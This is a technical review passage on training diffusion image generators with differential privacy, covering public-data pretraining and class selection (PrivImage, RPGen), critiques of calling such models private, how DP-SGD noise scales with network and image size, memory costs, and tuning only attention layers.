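These are the shares for Camelyon17. The paper's table of settings gives the same shares for CIFAR-10, although the main text misprints them and they add up to more than one. On CIFAR-10 the change lowered the FID from 11.6 to 9.8, a useful improvement but small next to the effect of pretraining. The MNIST model, which had no pretraining, did best with extra training at higher noise levels, from about 0.7 to 25. That fits the explanation, since an untrained network still has to learn the coarse layout of an image.

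### Choosing the public images privately

Most of ImageNet has little to do with any one private dataset. Li, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *PRIVIMAGE*, proposed pretraining only on the public classes that most resemble the private images. Finding those classes means looking at the private images, so this step needs privacy protection too. Their method, PrivImage, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the public dataset, which for ImageNet has 1,000 classes.
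2. Run it on every private image, and add one to the counts of the k₁ classes it considers most likely.
3. Add normal noise to every count.
4. Keep the k₂ classes with the highest noisy counts, and pretrain the generator on their public images.

Suppose the private set has three pictures of horses, and the public set has only zebras and bees. The classifier labels all three horses as zebras, so the counts are 3 for zebras and 0 for bees. Adding noise might change them to 2.7 and 1.5, and the generator would pretrain on zebras.

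One private image changes k₁ counts by one each, so the vector of counts changes by a Euclidean distance of √k₁. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂√k₁ to each count is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ₂. The accountant adds its privacy loss to that of DP-SGD.

This adds very little privacy loss because the method makes only one query and the counts are large. A later method with a similar query used a noise multiplier of 484 on CIFAR-10, which gives an ε of about 0.01 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by the formula for a single Gaussian release. CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class, so a class that many private images resemble still stands out despite the noise.

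If the private images have labels, PrivImage makes a separate list of counts for each private class and gives the selected public images that class's label. Pictures of zebras, for example, then carry the label "horse". The network learns roughly what to draw for each label before it trains on any private images.

Li and colleagues compared pretraining on a selected subset of ImageNet with pretraining on all of it, using diffusion models with 1.8 million weights. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, selection lowered the FID from 66.8 to 27.6 and raised the accuracy of a small convolutional classifier from 30.4% to 68.8%. At ε = 1, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 66.2%. On CelebA, which has less in common with ImageNet, selection helped much less, lowering the FID from 22.6 to 19.1 at ε = 10.

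The baseline in this comparison is weak, however. When Li and colleagues trained an 80-million-weight version of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method, they measured an FID of 22.9 and an accuracy of 24.3%, while the original paper reported 9.8 and 72.9%. Li and colleagues used different classifiers and only 5,000 images for the FID, but that is unlikely to explain an accuracy gap of almost 50 points. PrivImage reached 70.9% with 6.1 million weights, which is slightly below the published accuracy but with a thirteenth of the weights.

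Gong and colleagues, whose team overlaps with PrivImage's, made a better-matched comparison in their benchmark, using 3.8 million weights in both models. Selection raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 70.1% to 78.4% at ε = 10 and from 59.3% to 74.5% at ε = 1.

### Preparing the weights for noise

Wang, Peng and colleagues, in *RPGen*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, added another step to this recipe. DP-SGD pushes the weights in random directions. If small changes to the pretrained weights hardly affect the loss, this should do less damage. RPGen therefore selects public classes with noisy counts, much as PrivImage does, and pretrains on them with the objective

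min over θ, max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ: L(θ + Δ)

where L is the diffusion loss and Δ is a change to the weights of length at most γ. For each batch, the training code searches for the change that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Private tuning then uses ordinary DP-SGD. The extra work happens before any private training, so it has no privacy cost.

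On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, RPGen reached 73.4% accuracy and an FID of 26.5, compared with 68.8% and 27.6 for PrivImage. On CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, RPGen's FID was 37.1, while PrivImage's was 49.3 with a diffusion model and 38.2 with a GAN. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over six random seeds. Their baseline scores match those in the PrivImage paper, so they probably copied the scores instead of rerunning the methods.

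Most of RPGen's performance comes from selecting the data. Removing selection raised the FID on CIFAR-10 by 48.1%, while removing the weight perturbation raised it by only 4.3%, to about PrivImage's score. Small perturbations all helped a little, with the best result at γ = 0.2, but values above 0.5 made results worse.

The selection step can't have worked as well on CelebA, where the noise multiplier was 5,300. If the noise is in units of images, as the formula implies, noise alone gives about one in twenty empty classes a count above 8,700. CelebA's 162,770 training faces could give at most 18 classes a true count that high. RPGen picked 50 classes, so many of them must have been chosen largely by chance.

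### What makes public data useful

Gong and colleagues also varied the public data in experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. Pretraining helped every diffusion method they tried, but its effect on GANs was mixed, and one GAN-based method lost 8.2 points of accuracy. They suggest that GANs learn too little from a dataset as varied as ImageNet to benefit.

The kind of public image also matters. One study compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million training photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. On CIFAR-10, which shows objects as ImageNet does, accuracy averaged over the methods tested, including GANs, was 48.3% after pretraining on ImageNet and 42.3% after Places365. On Fashion-MNIST, which resembles neither public dataset, the averages were 77.2% and 76.1%.

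They also pretrained on parts of ImageNet. The matched 5% below is the 50 classes that PrivImage selected. "Diffusion" is the benchmark's version of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method. DP-FETA warms up on noisy average images, here after public pretraining. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 10.

| Part of ImageNet | Diffusion | DP-FETA | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched 5% | 78.9% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
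| Random 5% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% |
| Matched 5% and random 5% | 73.7% | 65.0% | 21.0% |
| Random 10% | 59.5% | 51.5% | 21.1% |
| Whole | 70.1% | 61.4% | 28.1% |

Pretraining the plain diffusion model on the matched 5% of ImageNet beats pretraining it on all of ImageNet by 8.8 points and on a random 5% by 25 points. Adding random images to the matched ones worsens the result. When the images are all chosen at random, using more of them helps, presumably because a larger sample contains more relevant pictures. The GAN reached 30.5% without pretraining, which is better than it did after pretraining on any of these subsets.

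The matched subset's labels, as well as its similar content, may help explain why it works so well. Gong and colleagues also compared conditional pretraining, in which each public image has one of the private dataset's labels, with unconditional pretraining, in which the label input is always zero. They conclude that conditional pretraining is much better because it teaches the network to connect labels with images. But only PrivImage chooses these labels by similarity. For the other methods, the benchmark assigns them at random, so a teapot may be labeled "frog", and the network has no real connection to learn.

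Without labels in pretraining, PrivImage's accuracy fell by 34.4 points to about 44%, far below the 70.1% that the plain diffusion model reached with all of ImageNet and random labels. Much of the matched subset's advantage therefore seems to come from its meaningful labels. Pretraining on the matched images with shuffled labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of the image selection, but the benchmark doesn't include that experiment.

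### Is public data really public?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling models private when they are pretrained on public images and then tuned with DP-SGD. DP-SGD protects only the images used for tuning, so the finished model may still reproduce pictures of people in the pretraining data.

Their main example is a language model, GPT-2, which could complete a real man's phone number and address. He had once published them alongside some technical documents. Suppose a company tuned GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict ε and advertised the result as privacy-preserving. The guarantee would not cover the man's details, which were in the pretraining data, so he would have little reason to be satisfied with it. Other people's data reach the web without their knowledge, for example from unsecured cameras.

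Image datasets have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that ImageNet contains nudity and pictures of children. They also note that TinyImages, the larger web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, was withdrawn by its makers after others found offensive images in it. Tuning may not remove what a generator learned from such pictures. In Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' test, the checking network still classified 8% of the generated images as more like ImageNet than CIFAR-10, although some of these may be errors.

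Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on personal information can do harm even if the information was already online, because the model can spread it to people who would never have found it. They compare this to collecting someone's scattered details and posting them together. They also doubt that developers could avoid misleading people by explaining more clearly which data they protect, because differential privacy is hard enough to understand without two classes of data. They worry that people who feel deceived will also lose trust in proper uses of differential privacy, such as the US census.

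A more practical answer is to pretrain on data that has been carefully curated or whose owners have consented. The image papers have done only a little of this. Gong and colleagues rejected LAION, a very large set of web images, because of privacy and copyright concerns, but they still used ImageNet. Pretraining on public images does not weaken the guarantee for a hospital's patients. The objection concerns the people in the public photographs and what the word "private" leads everyone else to expect.

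Tramèr and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the value of pretraining. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet, so fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 may teach it little more than how familiar objects look at low resolution. CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million captioned web images, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without any training on it, which means ε = 0. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reached only 88.0% with differentially private synthetic images at ε = 10.

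Public pretraining may help less with medical images. BASIC-L, another model trained on images from the web, scored only 59.6% on PCam, a two-class dataset of lymph-node patches like those in Camelyon17. That is slightly better than guessing, so a model can still learn a great deal from private images of this kind of tissue. Tramèr and colleagues mistakenly describe PCam as a skin-lesion dataset.

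In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues discuss some evidence against their position. Classifiers pretrained on large public image collections and then privately tuned on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results. But that work did not include a classifier trained privately from scratch, so it is unclear how much the pretraining helped.

### Medical and satellite images

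In their benchmark, Gong and colleagues trained the same 3.8-million-weight diffusion model on seven datasets, with and without ImageNet pretraining, for the same number of private updates. The X-ray work and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' Camelyon17 experiment lack this comparison. Each cell gives the result without pretraining, then the result with it.

| Dataset | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 10 | FID at ε = 10 |
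|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.9 → 59.3% | 36.8 → 70.1% | 110.1 → 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4 → 3.9% | 6.4 → 17.3% | 130.2 → 19.9 |
| CelebA | 74.5 → 89.4% | 91.8 → 94.0% | 28.8 → 8.1 |
| Camelyon | 80.6 → 85.2% | 79.5 → 84.8% | 29.2 → 6.1 |
| EuroSAT | 48.8 → 46.6% | 72.8 → 73.8% | 168.8 → 24.2 |
| MNIST | 89.2 → 94.5% | 97.7 → 97.4% | 4.4 → 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.4 → 79.2% | 85.6 → 85.4% | 17.1 → 6.2 |

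As Tramèr and colleagues would expect, pretraining raises accuracy by far the most on CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap with ImageNet's. But it also helps on Camelyon, by about five points at both privacy budgets. At ε = 10, this closed almost two-thirds of the gap to a classifier trained on the real patches without privacy, which reached 87.7% in the same benchmark. These accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier 91.1%, which came from a different test set and a pretrained classifier.

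Pretraining made almost no difference to accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT at ε = 10 and slightly lowered it at ε = 1, although there was plenty of room for improvement, since non-private accuracy is 97.5%. Pretraining did, however, reduce the FID from 168.8 to 24.2.

Part of that fall may reflect how FID is computed, since it uses an Inception network trained on ImageNet. The mismatch could also arise because FID ignores labels. The model may produce realistic satellite images but generate a river when given the label "forest". Pretraining with random labels may encourage this, and the model had only 842 private updates on EuroSAT to correct it. CIFAR-100 shows a similar pattern, with a good FID but an accuracy of only 17.3%.

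PrivImage's selection doesn't solve the problem, even though its labels aren't random. At ε = 10 it reached 71.0% on EuroSAT, below the model with no pretraining, and 82.9% on Camelyon, below the model pretrained on all of ImageNet. It was below the same models at ε = 1. Li and colleagues say their method has little to select when the public data differ greatly from the private data. The differences are only a few points and come from single reported figures, but they suggest a hospital shouldn't expect the gains seen on CIFAR-10.

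Public pretraining can still help with satellite images under other methods. In the same benchmark, a pretrained latent diffusion model tuned only through small added adapters reached 83.6% on EuroSAT at ε = 10, about 11 points more than the diffusion model trained from scratch.

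## Why does DP-SGD struggle with larger models and larger images?

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for every weight it trains, but clipping limits each image's whole gradient to length C, so the total noise grows with the size of the network while the signal doesn't. This is the usual reason for keeping private diffusion models small. Larger networks don't necessarily do worse, because noise in most of the weights may barely change the images, and published tests give only weak evidence that size hurts. The evidence that quality drops on larger images is much stronger, but noise from extra weights can't explain that drop, because those tests hardly changed the number of weights.

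### How the noise grows with the network

No clipped gradient is longer than C, so the average over a batch is at most about C long. The noise in that average has d entries, one for each trained weight, and each entry has a standard deviation of σ_DP·C/B. The expected squared length is the sum of d equal variances, so the length is about

σ_DP · C · √d / B

With millions of entries, the actual length hardly differs from this value. Dividing by C gives a noise-to-gradient ratio:

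R = σ_DP · √d / B

With the settings of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' MNIST run (σ_DP = 2.852 and B = 4,096), R is 0.9 for a network with 1.8 million weights, 6.2 for 80 million, and 20 for the 860 million in Stable Diffusion's denoising network. R compares the noise with the longest possible average gradient, but real averages are shorter because the gradients from different images point in partly different directions. If those directions were unrelated, the average of 4,096 gradients would be only about C/64 long.

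The length of the noise DP-SGD adds grows with the square root of the number of weights, so going from 1.8 million to 80 million weights makes the noise 6.7 times as long. Dockhorn and colleagues write that the length grows linearly, which would make it 44 times as long, but only the squared length grows linearly.

The table lists R for real training runs. It also lists the best downstream accuracy from a single classifier that was not pretrained and was trained on as many generated images as the usual comparison allows.

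| Run | Weights | B | σ_DP | R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockhorn, MNIST, ε = 10 | 1.75M | 4,096 | 2.49 | 0.8 | 98.1% |
| Dockhorn, MNIST, ε = 1 | 1.75M | 4,096 | 18.3 | 5.9 | 95.3% |
| Dockhorn, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 1.75M | 4,096 | 82.5 | 27 | 86.3% |
| Ghalebikesabi, MNIST, ε = 10 | 4.2M | 4,096 | 2.85 | 1.4 | 98.6% |
| Ghalebikesabi, CIFAR-10 after pretraining, ε = 10 | 80.4M | 16,384 | about 3 | 1.6 | 72.9% |

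The MNIST model at ε = 0.2 had a higher noise-to-signal ratio than a network the size of Stable Diffusion would have at σ_DP = 2.852, and it still learned to draw digits. Training can tolerate a high ratio in each update because the noise is independent from one update to the next. If the gradient pointed the same way for T updates, the total signal would be T times as large as in one update, but the total noise would be only about √T times as large. Over 4,400 updates, that would reduce a ratio of 27 to about 0.4. Real gradients change direction during training, so the true benefit is smaller.

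The ratio depends on batch size as well as the number of weights. In the last two rows, the CIFAR-10 model has 19 times as many weights as the MNIST model but nearly the same ratio, because its batches are four times as large.

### Why longer noise need not do more harm

Noise in a weight only matters if changing that weight changes the loss. To see how much damage the noise does, write one update of plain gradient descent as θ′ = θ − η(ḡ + ξ), where η is the learning rate, ḡ is the average clipped gradient and ξ is the privacy noise. Let g be the true gradient of the loss L, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. For small steps,

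L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η · g·(ḡ + ξ) + (η²/2) · (ḡ + ξ)ᵀ H (ḡ + ξ)

The noise has mean zero, so every term that contains ξ only once averages to zero. The entries of ξ are independent with variance s² = (σ_DP·C/B)², which makes the average of ξᵀHξ equal to s² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. The expected loss after the update is

E[L(θ′)] ≈ L(θ) − η · g·ḡ + (η²/2) · ḡᵀHḡ + (η²/2) · s² · Tr(H)

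The last term is the expected harm from privacy noise, and it doesn't contain d. The trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the independent directions, so the harm depends on the total curvature.

If every direction has the same curvature, the trace is proportional to d, and going from 1.8 million to 80 million weights makes the harm 44 times as large. Now suppose instead that 100 directions have a curvature of 10 and the rest have a curvature of one millionth. The trace then rises by only 8%, from about 1,002 for the smaller network to 1,080 for the larger one. The noise vector is still 6.7 times as long, but nearly all the extra length lies in directions where the loss is almost flat.

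The formula also gives the best learning rate for a single update:

η = g·ḡ / (ḡᵀHḡ + s² · Tr(H))

A network with a larger trace needs smaller steps and makes less progress in each one, which is a disadvantage when the privacy budget limits the number of updates. A test of network size also has to tune the learning rate separately for each network, because the larger network can look worse than it is at a shared learning rate.

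This calculation covers one small step. Over thousands of updates, the noise can move the weights far along flat directions, into regions where the loss may no longer be flat. Diffusion papers also use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. That probably changes little in a large network, where noise makes up most of nearly every gradient entry. Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size is then about the same for every weight, so it scales all the steps alike.

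### When only a few directions matter

In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied when the size of the model stops mattering. They credit Ma, Marinov and Zhang, who proved that the trace can replace the number of weights in the error bound as long as the trace stays bounded.

The older theory was pessimistic. It covers convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. With N training examples and weights confined to a fixed region, the gap between the private model's training loss and the best possible one is, in the worst case, proportional to

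√(d · ln(1/δ)) / (ε · N)

No private algorithm can beat this rate for every such loss. A model with 44 times as many weights would need 6.7 times as many examples to keep the same guarantee.

Li, Liu and colleagues get a better bound by assuming that gradients lie mostly in a few directions. For each number k, choose k directions that capture as much of the gradient as possible, and let G_k be the greatest length that the remaining part can have anywhere. G₀ is then the greatest length of the whole gradient. If G_k ≤ G₀ · k^(−c) for some c above ½, the gap is at most a constant times

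G₀ · D · ( √ln(1/δ) / (ε · N) )^(2c/(1+2c))

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights has dropped out. Unlike earlier results, this one doesn't require the gradients to lie entirely within a small set of directions.

The proof is difficult because noise in every direction moves the weights about √d away from the best ones. Splitting the directions into k important ones and a remainder isn't enough, because the distance in the remainder is so large that its product with even a tiny gradient can be large. The proof therefore divides the remainder into blocks, each with twice as many directions as the one before. The early blocks have few directions and so little noise, and the later ones have a lot of noise but almost no gradient, so the product of gradient and distance stays small in every block.

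The theorem is hard to apply to a real training run. It assumes a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have. Even if its error bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, d, the number of updates it assumes grows with d and with N², where N is the number of training images. For 60,000 images, N² is 3.6 billion, while the private MNIST run made 4,000 updates.

Their experiment on a language model is more relevant. They tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, at ε = 8. They trained only some of the matrices in its attention layers, about 7 million weights. Accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected the average clipped gradient from each of 2,000 updates, before adding noise, and worked out which directions accounted for most of these gradients.

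Then they trained again, keeping only the part of each average gradient in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions. They still added noise in all 7 million directions. With 100 directions, the model did as well as it had with the full gradient. Nearly all the useful signal therefore lay in about one direction in 70,000, and noise in the rest did little harm. The experiment is only a diagnostic, because they used gradients without noise to find the directions, so training this way isn't private. Li, Liu and colleagues also say the experiment doesn't fully confirm their condition, even near the final weights.

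None of the three main papers on private diffusion models reports how many directions matter for a denoiser, so the number is unknown. It could well be larger than for a sentiment classifier, which adapts existing knowledge to choose between two labels, while a diffusion model trained from scratch has to learn to produce whole images at every noise level. A pretrained diffusion model is closer to the language experiment, which may partly explain why Ghalebikesabi and colleagues could tune all 80.4 million weights.

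### Large private models in other fields

DP-SGD can train large classifiers and language models well, so a large number of weights is not a barrier in itself. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that the best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 was 63.4% in 2021. De and colleagues then reached 81.4% at the same ε with a 40-layer network and no public data, using large batches and averaging over several altered copies of each image. After pretraining on public data, they reached nearly 95% at ε = 1.

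Earlier groups had fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models on language tasks at ε between 2 and 6, with results close to those of ordinary training. Larger pretrained models also tended to lose less accuracy when trained privately. But as Li, Liu and colleagues point out, larger models are usually better pretrained too, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

Training from scratch is a stricter test. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna et al., 2025) found that, for a given amount of computing, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Google used this research to train VaultGemma, released in 2025. The model has a billion weights, was trained from scratch at ε = 2, and performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training from scratch therefore works for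 models far larger than any private diffusion model, but the quality is substantially lower than with non-private training.

Large batches make this possible. With σ_DP = 1 and 500,000 examples in a batch, a model with a billion weights would have a ratio R of only 0.06. A text corpus has billions of passages to fill such batches, but a hospital might have only 10,000 scans, and even CelebA has only about 160,000 images. The benefit of large batches should carry over to diffusion models, but most private image collections are too small to take full advantage of it.

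A diffusion loss is also noisier than the loss for text. A passage of a thousand words gives a language model about a thousand predictions, whose gradients are averaged before clipping, while one noised image gives a diffusion model a gradient at a single random noise level. Noise multiplicity partly compensates for this, but it multiplies the computation.

### Why larger batches need more data or more budget

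The formula for R suggests an easy remedy, since B is in the denominator. But a larger batch also raises the sampling rate, so σ_DP has to rise to keep the same ε. When σ_DP is well above 1, it has to be about

σ_DP ≈ c · B · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (ε · N)

where c is a constant and T is the number of updates. Substituting this into R gives

R ≈ c · √(d · T · ln(1/δ)) / (ε · N)

and the batch size cancels. Apart from the constant, this is the worst-case bound again with an extra factor of √T. When σ_DP is near or below 1, the noise multiplier rises more slowly than the batch size, so larger batches do help somewhat.

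The table applies the Rényi formula to the MNIST run, which has 60,000 images and 4,000 updates. The last column gives the noise in each entry of the average gradient, relative to the original run and for the same C.

| Change | σ_DP | ε | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (B = 4,096) | 2.85 | 8.8 | 1 |
| B = 16,384 | 11 | 8.8 | 0.96 |
| B = 16,384, with 1,000 updates | 5.6 | 8.8 | 0.49 |
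| B = 16,384, with 240,000 images | 2.85 | 8.8 | 0.25 |
| B = 16,384, with σ_DP unchanged | 2.85 | about 50 | 0.25 |

Quadrupling the batch size alone reduces the noise by only 4%. Also cutting the number of updates to a quarter halves the noise, but gives the model fewer steps to learn. Cutting the noise to a quarter without losing updates requires either four times as many private images or an ε of about 50, a privacy guarantee too weak to mean much.

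A larger batch also averages over more images, so the gradient depends less on which ones are in the batch. The table does not show this benefit.

By the same formula, private data must grow in proportion to √d to keep R constant as the network grows. Going from 1.8 million to 80 million weights would take 6.7 times as many images, or over a million when starting from a collection the size of CelebA. Going from 1.8 million weights to a network the size of Stable Diffusion would take 22 times as many. If few directions matter, a larger R may be tolerable and much less data could be enough.

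### Memory and computing time

Clipping requires the length of each image's gradient, and the simplest way to get these lengths is to store all the gradients. At four bytes per weight, the gradient of a 1.8-million-weight network takes about 7 megabytes for one image and 29 gigabytes for a batch of 4,096. With 80 million weights, the gradients for the same batch would take 1.3 terabytes. Dockhorn and colleagues found that the peak memory use of Opacus, the library they used, was even higher, growing with the square of the batch size.

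Processing the batch in small groups saves memory but not time. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did this for batches of up to 32,768 images.

Another solution is ghost clipping, which finds the length of each image's gradient without storing the gradient. Suppose a fully connected layer has input a, and b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights consists of every entry of b multiplied by every entry of a, so its length is ‖a‖ · ‖b‖. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the code can compute the length from 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It combines the lengths from all layers into ‖g‖, multiplies each image's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖), and runs the backward pass again. The ordinary summed gradient from this second pass is the sum of the clipped gradients. Dockhorn and colleagues mention this method but note that few libraries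 offered it at the time.

Ghost clipping helps less in the convolutional layers that diffusion models use. A convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the squared length becomes a sum over all pairs of positions:

‖g‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ·aₜ)(bₛ·bₜ)

Here aₛ is the patch of input at position s and bₛ is the output gradient there. The sum has about a million pairs at 32 × 32 and about 268 million at 128 × 128. A small 3 × 3 convolution with 32 input and 32 output channels has only 9,216 weights, so storing its gradient takes less memory. Ghost clipping is better suited to the deeper layers, which have more channels and fewer positions. Noise multiplicity increases the number of positions by a factor of K and the number of pairs by a factor of K², because clipping applies to the average over all K copies.

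Computing time also grows with K. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' MNIST run made 4,000 updates, each using 128 noised copies of each of 4,096 images, or about 2.1 billion noised digits in total. Ho and colleagues' non-private CIFAR-10 model used about 102 million noised images, a twentieth as many, although CIFAR-10 images are far harder to generate.

Dockhorn and colleagues argue that computing power is rarely the bottleneck in private training because the privacy budget runs out first, though their own experiments only partly support this. Their CelebA models trained for about four days on eight V100 GPUs. On ImageNet, they stopped at 100 passes with K = 8 noised copies of each image because the dataset was too large for longer training or more copies. Larger images also require more computation, since a convolutional network does roughly four times the work when height and width double.

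### Do larger private diffusion models do worse?

Dockhorn and colleagues reported that smaller networks did better but gave no figures, so it isn't clear which sizes they tried, how much worse the larger ones did, or whether each size had its own learning rate. Carlini and colleagues reported failed runs on CIFAR-10, but those runs didn't isolate the effect of network size.

In the clearest published test, Gong and colleagues trained PrivImage, which first pretrains on selected ImageNet classes, at four model sizes on CIFAR-10 with ε = 10. The table gives downstream accuracy.

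| Weights | Accuracy with B = 4,096 | Accuracy with B = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| 11.1 million | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| 19.6 million | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| 44.2 million | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The largest network, with 44.2 million weights, had the best result at both batch sizes. At a fixed batch size and noise multiplier, its noise vector is 3.4 times as long as that of the network with 3.8 million weights, yet its accuracy was about one point higher. Gong and colleagues point to the fall from 78.2% to 76.0% at 19.6 million weights as a sign that larger networks can suffer from the extra noise, but if noise had caused that fall, the largest network should have done even worse.

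The fall is probably too large to come from the choice of test images, since chance error for an accuracy measured on 10,000 images is about 0.4 points. It could easily come from the training run, because each cell is a single figure and one unlucky run or badly suited learning rate would explain 76.0%. The 76.0% cell also provides most of the evidence for Gong and colleagues' conclusion that larger networks benefit more from larger batches. The larger batch raised accuracy by 2.8 points at 19.6 million weights but made no difference at 44.2 million.

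In a wider comparison on CIFAR-10, they tested diffusion models with 3.8 million to 80 million weights and GAN generators with 3.8 million to 19.4 million. They concluded that larger models don't always do better, which is a weaker claim than saying that larger models do worse.

According to Gong and colleagues, PrivImage found that once extra weights stop improving a generator, making it larger can make it worse under DP-SGD. The best size would then be the smallest that can represent the data well, since any further weights would only add noise. PrivImage's published CIFAR-10 accuracy was about two points higher with 6.1 million weights than with 1.8 million, so the best size is probably larger than that of Dockhorn and colleagues' networks, at least after pretraining.

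Pretraining limits what these PrivImage results can show, because a larger network can learn more from public images, which may hide the harm that noise does during private tuning. A proper test would be to train diffusion models from scratch at sizes from about 2 million to 80 million weights, tune the learning rate for each, and repeat every run with several random seeds. Until someone does that, the only support for very small networks is one unquantified remark and an argument about noise that may not apply.

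### Larger images

Dockhorn and colleagues expect larger images to be a challenge unless the number of training images grows too, because larger images need larger networks, which receive more noise. They suggest that architectures with fewer weights might help.

Gong and colleagues tested several methods on CelebA at three resolutions with ε = 10, keeping the diffusion network at 3.8 million weights. Each cell gives FID and downstream accuracy for labelling faces as male or female. The "Pretrained diffusion" model was pretrained on all of ImageNet.

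| Method | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 28.8 / 91.8% | 106.7 / 78.7% | 210.8 / 71.1% |
| DP-FETA | 24.8 / 94.2% | 89.4 / 82.6% | 173.6 / 69.3% |
| Pretrained diffusion | 8.1 / 94.0% | 91.7 / 92.7% | 121.1 / 74.1% |
| PrivImage | 11.3 / 92.0% | 23.6 / 91.3% | 106.3 / 61.2% |

Every method gets much worse on larger images. At 128 × 128, a classifier trained on faces generated by PrivImage does no better than always guessing the more common sex.

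Some of the rise in FID may be unrelated to privacy. FID enlarges small images before passing them to the Inception network, so at 32 × 32 the real faces are also blurry and easier to match. At 128 × 128 a generator must also reproduce hair and skin texture. Testing non-private models of the same size at each resolution would show how much of the rise this explains, but the benchmark doesn't include them. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that DP-SGD struggles with larger images, because telling men from women should be no harder in a sharper photograph.

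Gong and colleagues give much the same explanation as Dockhorn and colleagues, adding that larger images need more precise gradients and perhaps more updates. But the network Gong and colleagues used was the same size at every resolution, so the decline in this test can't have come from adding noise to more weights.

Dockhorn and colleagues' experiment supports this. To generate 64 × 64 faces, they added one more layer of downsampling and upsampling, which raised the number of weights from 1.80 million to 2.00 million and the length of the noise vector by about 5%. FID rose from 21.1 to 78.3. The images were distorted but recognisable as faces.

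The network's 3.8 million weights may also be too few for larger images, and Gong and colleagues say that a larger network might do better. This can't be the main problem at 64 × 64, because PrivImage, which uses the same network as DPDM and differs only in its pretraining, reached an FID of 23.6, compared with DPDM's 106.7. The network can therefore represent faces of that size fairly well, but DPDM didn't learn to do so from private training alone. At 128 × 128, no diffusion model in the table got an FID below 106, so the network may well be too small there.

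The choice of diffusion noise levels may also contribute. A given σ hides less of a larger image, because each part of the image covers more pixels and the noise averages out over them. From 32 × 32 to 128 × 128, every pixel becomes a 4 × 4 block, and averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image therefore needs σ = 4 to hide as much as σ = 1 does at 32 × 32.

The EDM recipe, which Dockhorn and colleagues used for CelebA, spends 16% of its training effort above σ = 1, but only 6% above σ = 2, the equivalent level at 64 × 64, and 1.6% above σ = 4. Without an adjustment, a model for larger images gets very little training on the overall layout of a face, which is already hard to learn with private training. Shifting the noise levels upwards would add no weights and use no privacy budget, but neither group reports trying it.

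## Can a large model be tuned privately by training only part of it?

DP-SGD adds noise only to the weights it trains, so one way to tune a large public model privately is to freeze most of its weights. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, so cutting that number from 80 million to 500,000 makes the noise about 13 times smaller. The value of ε doesn't depend on how many weights DP-SGD trains. Models tuned this way have produced 256 × 256 faces with an FID below 20 at ε = 10. However, the results depend more on which weights are trained and what the frozen part has already learned than on how many weights are trained.

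### Tuning only the attention layers

*DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) started from latent diffusion models pretrained on public images. A latent diffusion model includes an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a smaller code. If the encoder halves the height and width, a 64 × 64 colour image becomes a 32 × 32 code with three channels, which has a quarter as many numbers. The diffusion model learns to generate codes, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into images.

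Their method, DP-LDM, keeps the autoencoder fixed and runs DP-SGD on the codes of the private images. It trains only the diffusion model's attention layers and, for models that take labels or captions, the conditioning embedder that turns these into numbers. An attention layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) · V, with Q = ψW_Q, K = φW_K and V = φW_V

Here ψ contains the features at each position in the image, and φ represents the label or caption in cross-attention and equals ψ in self-attention. Attention compares each position's query, a row of Q, with every key, a row of K with length d_k. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values, the rows of V. DP-SGD trains the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V.

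Liu and colleagues reason that attention selects among features that the convolutional layers compute, and that a new dataset may need a different selection from much the same features. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, training only the attention in layers 9 to 16 gave an FID of 8.4, while training the residual blocks, which contain most of the convolutions, gave 105.5. Training the attention in all 16 layers gave 25.8, so the choice of attention layers also matters.

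The best CIFAR-10 result is slightly better than the FID of 9.8 that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues got by tuning all 80.4 million weights of their model. Tuning took 15 GPU-hours, compared with a reported 1,250 on a faster processor for the larger model, although Liu and colleagues also used 192 GPU-hours for pretraining.

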